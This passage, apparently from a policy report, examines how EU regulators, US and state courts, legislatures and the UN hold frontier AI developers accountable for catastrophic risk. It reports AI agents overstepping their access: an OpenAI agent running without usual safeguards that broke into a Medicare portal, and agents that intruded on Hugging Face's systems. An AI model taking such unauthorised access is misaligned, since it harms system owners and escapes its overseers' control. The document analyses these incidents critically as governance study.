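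The Commission can use its powers to inspect to learn about a model. An evaluator with the model's weights and an employee's level of access can run tests that the developer never thought of or chose not to run. The Commission can also learn things from people other than the developer's managers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a channel through which companies that build products on a model can report its provider. An employee who knows that a system card left out a bad result can now report it. If a developer uses misleading information to persuade the Commission to close a case, the Commission can reopen it.

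Even with these powers, the office still depends partly on developers. It may begin an evaluation when a company's answers are insufficient or the scientists raise an alert, so a company that gives plausible answers could delay the test that would expose it. Mondaq describes powers to enter premises and interview staff only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models behind them. Testing a model can show that its safeguards fail, but is less likely to show that an executive knew they would fail and released the model anyway.

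Staff matter as much as legal powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample authority to inspect the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. A regulator with too few engineers tends to rely on what the company's engineers write. The AI Office, with around 40 people, could do the same, especially since Virkkunen says that models are getting harder to evaluate and that the work needs time and a high level of expertise. With several times as many staff, it could test a sample of developers' claims every year without waiting for a reason to doubt them. Developers would then have to assume that the Office might check any claim in their system cards.

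It is legally unclear when the AI Office can begin inspecting a model. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) think this may put developers' internal testing out of the Office's reach. The Commission can argue that Article 55 obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use. Nobody has yet tested the point in court. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The AI Office can act on that view once a model is for sale. If the lawyers are right, it could not do so while the model was still in training, and the decision to stop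 a dangerous training run would remain with the company's managers and board.

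## Legal accountability: courts and those who can sue

A judge can order a company to stop an activity even if its managers, directors and shareholders all want to continue, and can make executives answer questions under oath. But first, someone with the right to sue has to bring a case, identify a law the developer has broken, support the claim with evidence the court will accept, and ask for something the court can order. A case about catastrophic risk can fail on any of these requirements, and several have failed because the plaintiff had no right to sue.

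### Who may bring a case

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court interprets this as requiring plaintiffs to have legal standing. A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that is "actual or imminent", that the injury results from the defendant's conduct, and that a ruling is likely to remedy it.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) addressed how imminent an injury has to be. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad, and some had paid to travel to meet their contacts in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid an injury that does not meet that test. The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes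 accepted a "substantial risk" instead, but did not say how large a risk has to be.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether people can claim damages for a risk that never led to harm. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose files it had sent to businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because no one outside the agency had seen their files. A person exposed to a future harm may still seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, if the risk is imminent and substantial. News publishers who sued OpenAI over the use of their articles in training met neither test, because they had shown no actual harm and no substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their work (Loeb & Loeb, 2024, *Raw Story Media Inc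 v OpenAI Inc*).

Some courts have let plaintiffs sue over quite small risks when the harm was grave. A federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 1996, in a case about forest fires, that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. In 2006 the same court let an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about one in 200,000. Since the group had nearly 500,000 members, the judges could infer that two to four of them would develop the disease.

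That inference is much weaker for a catastrophe. If 500,000 people each run a separate risk of one in 200,000, the chance that at least one falls ill is about 92 per cent. If the risk is instead of a single event that would kill all of them or none, the chance that anyone is harmed is still one in 200,000. The expected number of victims is 2.5 in both cases, but a judge can say that somebody will very probably be injured only in the first. A group suing over a catastrophe therefore gains nothing from having many members.

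The Supreme Court came closest to accepting a remote catastrophe as grounds for a lawsuit in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where it let a state sue over greenhouse gases and called the risk of catastrophic harm remote but real. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, relied on that case when he sued OpenAI. He wanted a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had adequate safeguards. He wrote in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that OpenAI had itself called for these safeguards.

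The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) for lack of standing. Hunt's complaint said that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, which the judge found too speculative. Hunt also had not shown that these harms would affect him differently from other residents. He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, but the judge replied that expertise does not confer standing in federal court. An order against OpenAI alone would also have left its competitors free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. The judge distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because Congress had authorised the kind of challenge brought in that case but not the kind Hunt brought.

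The judge also quoted a 2024 ruling in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which the court told another group of plaintiffs worried about AI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She let Hunt amend most of his claims, which he did. On 9 October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

State courts have their own rules on standing, which is probably one reason the more recent suits are there. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to. Four nonprofits made this argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy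 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that the danger from the companies' models had forced them to divert resources from other planned work. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from medical groups in 2024, so the nonprofits would have had more difficulty establishing standing in federal court. A state attorney general generally doesn't have to show this kind of injury, because the office sues on behalf of the public.

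### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In the best-known attempt to have a court prevent the end of the world, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal court in Hawaii in March 2008 to delay the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European laboratory, was about to switch on this particle accelerator near Geneva, and they feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Their legal claim was much narrower. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action", and on the Department of Energy's partial funding of the collider.

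The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The judge held that the project was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control it. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but for lack of standing. It held that a speculative fear was not an injury, and that a study by a US agency would not have prevented the feared destruction because the US government was only an observer on CERN's council. In the same year Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint. It held that a plaintiff must show at least a conceivable way in which the experiment could cause the feared damage, however large that damage is.

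*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) takes up the question these judges never reached. To decide whether to halt an activity until trial, a judge normally weighs the harm each side would suffer. If one of those harms is the destruction of the planet, almost any probability above zero outweighs the harm of a delay, so anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop anything. But a judge who ignored all small probabilities could never stop an experiment that really was dangerous. Relying on experts doesn't solve the problem, because most people who could follow the physics worked in the field and many had something to gain from the collider.

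Johnson proposes that judges examine how the scientists reached their estimate. A judge who cannot check the equations can still ask whether the underlying theory is well tested and whether the scientists may have made mistakes. The judge can also ask whether reviewers were too trusting, and whether money, careers or loyalty to colleagues could have influenced the conclusion.

The collider's own safety studies show what such questions might turn up. One early argument was that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. Another was that cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. Critics pointed out that black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast enough to escape into space, while some of the collider's might stay. In 2008 physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars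 are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived. A judge could fairly ask why the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, though the final argument was stronger than the first and the collider has since run for years without a black hole doing any damage.

The same questions would work for a system card. A judge needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask who designed the tests, whether the testers' pay depended on the release, or whether the company found a new reason to call the model safe after its first reason failed.

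In the AI cases, unlike the collider case, the defendants themselves say the danger is real. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits' filing in San Francisco, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper's warning that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks, could "permanently destroy humanity". This should make it harder for the companies to dismiss the plaintiffs' fears as fantasy. However, these statements are about AI in general and do not establish that any one company's next model would cause a disaster, or that stopping it would prevent one.

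### Legal grounds

Negligence is the most familiar basis for a claim. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage. A company cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio and lost its cargo in a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but one cost little compared with the cargo, so going without it was unreasonable. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula: a precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. If a $50 million safeguard would remove a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, P × L is $100 million, which exceeds B, so omitting the safeguard would be negligent.

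Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal weight because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. They also expect developers that document their safety work well to face less liability. A cautious company lawyer might disagree, since a plaintiff could use a memo that accurately describes a known danger as evidence against the company.

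Product liability covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, and in many American states the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Lawyers long doubted whether software was a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on a California law that prevents a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

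These grounds generally require damage that has already happened. Anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs another ground, such as public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with the community's health, safety or comfort. OpenAI argued in *Hunt* that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex, 2025). The judge did not need to rule on that argument.

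In their San Francisco suit, the nonprofits combine nuisance with the Unfair Competition Law, which Nagle notes in *Just the Docs* is their only claim. According to Athrappully, they accuse the companies of violating public policies that include the safe development of frontier AI and the protection of computers against unauthorised access. The suit has a better chance on computer access, because the nonprofits can point to intrusions that have already happened. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A judge could find for the plaintiffs on those intrusions alone, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

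### What a judge may hear as evidence

If a case survives the early motions, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The court can then learn things that a developer would never put in a system card. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission produced emails, diary entries and text messages, and two former directors testified about why the board removed Sam Altman in 2023. But according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers.

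Federal judges must also screen expert testimony for reliability. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told them to consider whether the expert's theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court later extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires whoever calls the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied properly.

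Parts of a catastrophic-risk claim could pass this screen. Suppose an engineer tried 1,000 times to make a model give instructions for a weapon and succeeded 30 times. Other engineers can repeat the test, and the judge can ask how the engineer counted a success. But if an expert puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent, nobody can check the figure by repeating a test or say how often such forecasts turn out right, and specialists' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

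A developer's expert must meet the same standard to testify that its safeguards are sufficient, but the rule is harder on plaintiffs because they bear the burden of proof. If neither side can present a reliable estimate of the danger, the developer wins.

The complaints often quote chief executives, partly because American courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, and these don't have to meet the standard for expert testimony. Florida's attorney general wrote in its motion against OpenAI that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Even after a judge admits a statement like Amodei's 25 per cent figure, the parties can dispute how much weight it deserves. A company can reply that its chief executive was giving a personal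 view about the future that wasn't based on any method.

Judges have more help when a government agency has already studied the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that no nuclear waste would escape from permanent storage, although nobody had yet built such a store. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld that assumption without dissent. It said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

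*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended another kind of deference. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court told them to interpret statutes themselves, though they still defer to agencies on facts and scientific judgement. If Congress created an AI regulator, a court would probably accept the regulator's finding that a model could help to make a pathogen, but would decide for itself whether the statute allowed a ban. The European dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still being tested is also about what a law means.

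No American agency has made an official finding on whether any particular frontier model is safe enough to release. A judge in a case against a developer therefore has no agency judgement to defer to, and the company's own assessment is only one party's evidence. Federal judges may appoint a neutral expert, but they rarely do, and in an AI case they would face Johnson's problem of finding someone who is both qualified and independent.

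### Injunctions and damages

When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a federal judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, how the order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. That standard is hard to meet when the feared disaster has a probability below one half. State courts apply their own tests, though many are similar.

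Judges act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a court in San Francisco that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. The order protected one person from one user, and OpenAI could comply by leaving his account suspended.

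The nonprofits ask the court for a far broader order barring five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best, and stopping AI from directing AI research on its own. By suing five developers together, they partly avoid the objection that defeated Hunt, although developers in China could carry on. A judge would also have to decide how to measure whether one model is "more capable" than another, since a new model can be better at coding and worse at something else. Enforcing the order would probably require a technical monitor with access to all five companies.

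Damages are easier for a court to manage, but they cannot fully deter a harm larger than the company's assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Suppose a company with assets A could do harm H. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the harm by d is worth d × H to society. If H is larger than A, the safeguard is worth only d × A to the company, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

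The developer in the earlier example is worth $500 billion and runs a one in a thousand risk each year of doing $50 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the public's expected loss by $25 billion a year but save the shareholders only $250 million. A developer that considered only its liability would not pay $1 billion a year for it. Liability also could not be enforced after an accident that killed everyone, since no plaintiff or court would be left.

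### Proposals to extend liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses. When a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the developer would pay for both the harm and the larger risk it took. To deter developers properly, the extra payment should equal the expected harm that ordinary damages cannot cover, divided by the probability that a near miss occurs and ends in court.

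In the example above, ordinary damages cannot cover about $49.5 billion of the expected harm each year. If the developer expected two such near misses a year, each should cost it almost $25 billion. If it expected one every ten years, the payment would have to be $495 billion, nearly the company's entire value. The method therefore works only if near misses are far more common than catastrophes.

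American law is also an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, the award would usually be capped at $90 million, a tiny fraction of what the formula requires. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, which would include everyone else a disaster would have killed. Weil would also need courts or legislatures to relax the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. Juries would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which even experts cannot do reliably. And a developer facing a $25 billion penalty for a near miss would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

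Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to prevent AI accidents. They could inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones, so the developer would pay for poor safety before any disaster. But insurers set prices largely from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

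When insurers can't cover all the damage an industry might cause, governments may limit its liability, as the United States did with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the most the industry can insure. The cap is now roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The Act ensures that victims receive some money quickly, but damage above the cap gives operators no financial reason to be more careful. Nuclear safety depends much more on licensing and inspection than on lawsuits, and the same would probably be true of AI.

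### The current docket

No court has yet ruled on whether a developer's claim about catastrophic risk is true. The main court cases about safety stood as follows in late 2026.

| Case | What the plaintiff wants | Position |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt v. OpenAI**, federal court in Hawaii | Keep ChatGPT out of the state until it has adequate safeguards | Judge found no standing in September 2025; Hunt amended the complaint |
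| **Musk v. OpenAI**, federal court in California | Damages for OpenAI's charitable arm; removal of Altman from the board | Jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late; he plans to appeal |
| **Deaths and injuries linked to ChatGPT**, mainly California courts | Damages and stronger safeguards for users | Many cases joined in one state proceeding |
| **Florida v. OpenAI**, state court | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; limits on use by minors | Request for an injunction pending in mid-November 2026 |
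| **Eight states v. OpenAI**, separate state courts | Penalties; no self-improving models unless aligned with human values | States sued on 14 October 2026 |
| **Four nonprofits v. five developers**, state court in California | No models more capable than today's best | Nonprofits sued on 12 November 2026 |

Musk's case came closest to a full public examination of OpenAI's conduct. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

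The cases about deaths and injuries may have more practical effect. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven suits that victims and their families brought that month over psychological harm. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the two cases differed enough to proceed in parallel. If cases like these reach trial, juries will have to decide what tests a careful developer runs before a release and how it should respond to warnings from its own staff. Later plaintiffs could use those answers in a case about a larger disaster.

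State attorneys general began with warnings about harm to individual users. In August 2025, California's attorney general and 44 others wrote to 12 companies about sexualised conversations between chatbots and children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). That December, 42 attorneys general sent a letter that demanded better testing and cited at least six deaths (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

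Florida has gone furthest. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 after learning that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. Uthmeier filed a civil suit on 1 June, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The suit alleges deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. On 28 September he asked for the temporary ban on new models. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would legally need outside approval for its research, and somebody would have to decide who was independent enough to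 give it.

The eight other states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A court can decide that by comparing what OpenAI told parents with what it knew, without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is closer to the conduct that worries people about catastrophic risk. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states also want to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge who took up that request would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, and AI researchers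 do not agree on that.

Only the attorney general, an elected politician in both California and New York, can seek penalties under the two state laws written for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue, while California's frontier Act lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. The San Francisco nonprofits are trying to get around this limit by invoking California's policy on frontier AI through the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have sometimes allowed plaintiffs to base claims under that law on other statutes, but the companies can argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. If the companies are right, a false statement about catastrophic risk in a system card would go unpunished under the frontier Act unless the attorney general chose to bring a case.

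## Political accountability: legislatures, governments and voters

California's attorney general is elected, so voters who dislike how the office enforces the state's frontier AI law can vote for someone else. Voters don't choose who runs a developer, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI, so they can influence the company only through the politicians they elect. Most of those politicians have no authority over a developer until they pass a law or offer it a contract.

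### The chain of delegation

In a parliamentary democracy such as Australia's, authority passes from voters down to officials, and explanations go back up the same chain. An official explains a mistake to the minister, the minister explains it to parliament, and members of parliament face the voters at the next election. The United States has two chains, because voters elect the president and Congress separately. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission has to satisfy both the president and Congress.

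In a chain of delegation, those higher up can usually choose who does a job, give them instructions, demand reports and replace them if they perform badly. A legislature has none of these powers over a private developer because it never appointed the company to do a job. It can instead invite executives to explain themselves, subpoena them (order them to testify or hand over documents), pass a law, or withhold public contracts.

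Legislatures have the most power over developers when they pass laws, which can turn a voluntary practice into a duty and create a regulator to enforce it. But legislation is slow, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person by statute. Courts have been willing to assume that this protection covers companies. Withholding contracts is quicker. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared that Russian intelligence could exploit it. Kaspersky sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Congress was protecting government computers, not punishing the company. Congress could likewise bar agencies from buying models from a developer that would not let outsiders test them, though this would matter less to a company that sells mainly to private customers.

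### How a legislative inquiry works

An inquiry begins when a majority or a committee chair decides to hold one, so the party in control largely determines what gets investigated. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. They will chair its committees from January. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that someone will need to "plant new forests", according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

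US congressional committees usually invite witnesses first. If someone refuses, most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees generally need a vote or the consent of the other party's senior member. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, such as finding out whether the country needs a new law. Australian committees can also summon witnesses, but cannot enforce a summons against someone who stays abroad. Mark Zuckerberg turned down repeated requests from a British parliamentary committee in 2018, and the only consequence was bad publicity.

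Committee staff draft many of the questions, often after talking to critics and former employees of the company. In the US House, each member normally has five minutes to ask them, and a well-prepared witness can use up that time with two long answers. Staff can learn more in private interviews, where they may spend hours on one subject.

Unlike lying to Congress, giving a vague answer is not a crime, but a member can ask again, request a written reply or demand the documents behind the answer. If a witness defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to refer the witness for prosecution for contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, then decides whether to prosecute. Under President Biden, it prosecuted Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who served four months in 2024. A Democratic Congress that wanted to punish an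 executive on good terms with Trump would need Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. Congress could also sue for the testimony, but that can take years.

A chamber of Australia's parliament can itself punish contempt, with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person, and a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. Based on the daily figure in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI spends more than the maximum company fine every hour searching its records for misbehaviour by its agents.

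A legislative committee ends an inquiry with a report, which the government may ignore. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* describes an eight-month inquiry by an Australian Senate committee in 2024. The committee complained that technology companies had avoided its questions, and it recommended a law treating general-purpose models as high-risk. In December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

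### The Medicare hearing

The next Australian inquiry concerned a specific incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

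Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
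| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public, in New York | 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney | 109 |
| 23 November | The government tables its correspondence in parliament | 157 |

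The joint select committee on AI has 12 members, from Labor, the Liberals and the independents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear, so OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. When a member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

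He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. This meant that the government's knowledge of such incidents depended on developers choosing to report them. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

The hearing had most of the elements of an accountability forum. An executive had to answer questions and justify the company's conduct, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". The obligation to appear was weaker, since Altman could stay away. The consequences so far are mainly embarrassment and the prospect of new rules. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It has also considered mandatory reporting and whether the breach was illegal, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

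The committee needed little expertise to decide that OpenAI had waited too long, but it was less able to judge Kwon's assurance that the company now monitors training in real time, with an alarm that sounds if a model uses the internet improperly. Kwon pointed out that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is evidence that the company now quickly reports the intrusions it detects, but not that it detects all of them.

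The committee also heard from Anthropic's head of safeguards, who said a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but no member could check that claim either.

Parliament learned more in November, when the minister for government services released the correspondence at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The documents showed that the government had also been slow. Nobody at Services Australia read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and another eight days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's agreement. Because ministers answer to parliament, senators could ask for these records and learn about OpenAI's conduct without having to get documents from the company.

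### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on the day Albanese announced the breach. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council also heard from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

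At a Security Council briefing, guests speak and member states deliver statements, most of them written in advance, but nobody cross-examines the guests. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He did not have to show that OpenAI had such evidence for the agent that broke into Medicare. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but he did not have to explain how anyone would judge what was necessary.

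According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio, another guest, urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and called the race "the product of choices".

The Council passed no collective judgement. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed any global regulatory scheme, while China's ambassador called for closer cooperation.

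The Security Council could require every state to adopt laws on AI, as it did in 2004 with laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and they include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. At the September briefing, the executives did not have to answer questions, and the Council passed no judgement and imposed no consequences. The briefing was therefore closer to publicity than to accountability, though it let governments without AI companies of their own hear the executives directly.

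### The White House Accord

Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. His administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

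*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check this monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

Most of the questioning therefore happens inside the company. The auditor reports to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a testing method. A developer could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

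The government does ask developers for some answers. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that began work in October, told them to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the administration met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

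The Accord has no penalties and assigns nobody to judge publicly whether a company has complied. Trump called it "morally binding". Like other voluntary standards, it may still matter in a negligence case. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that this could extend even to companies that did not sign, so a plaintiff could ask why a developer had no external auditor when its competitors did. If a company falsely told customers that it complied, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive.

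The president can also reward or punish companies in other ways, such as through government contracts. This power may make them take the Accord seriously, but he would be free to use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Technical advice for legislators

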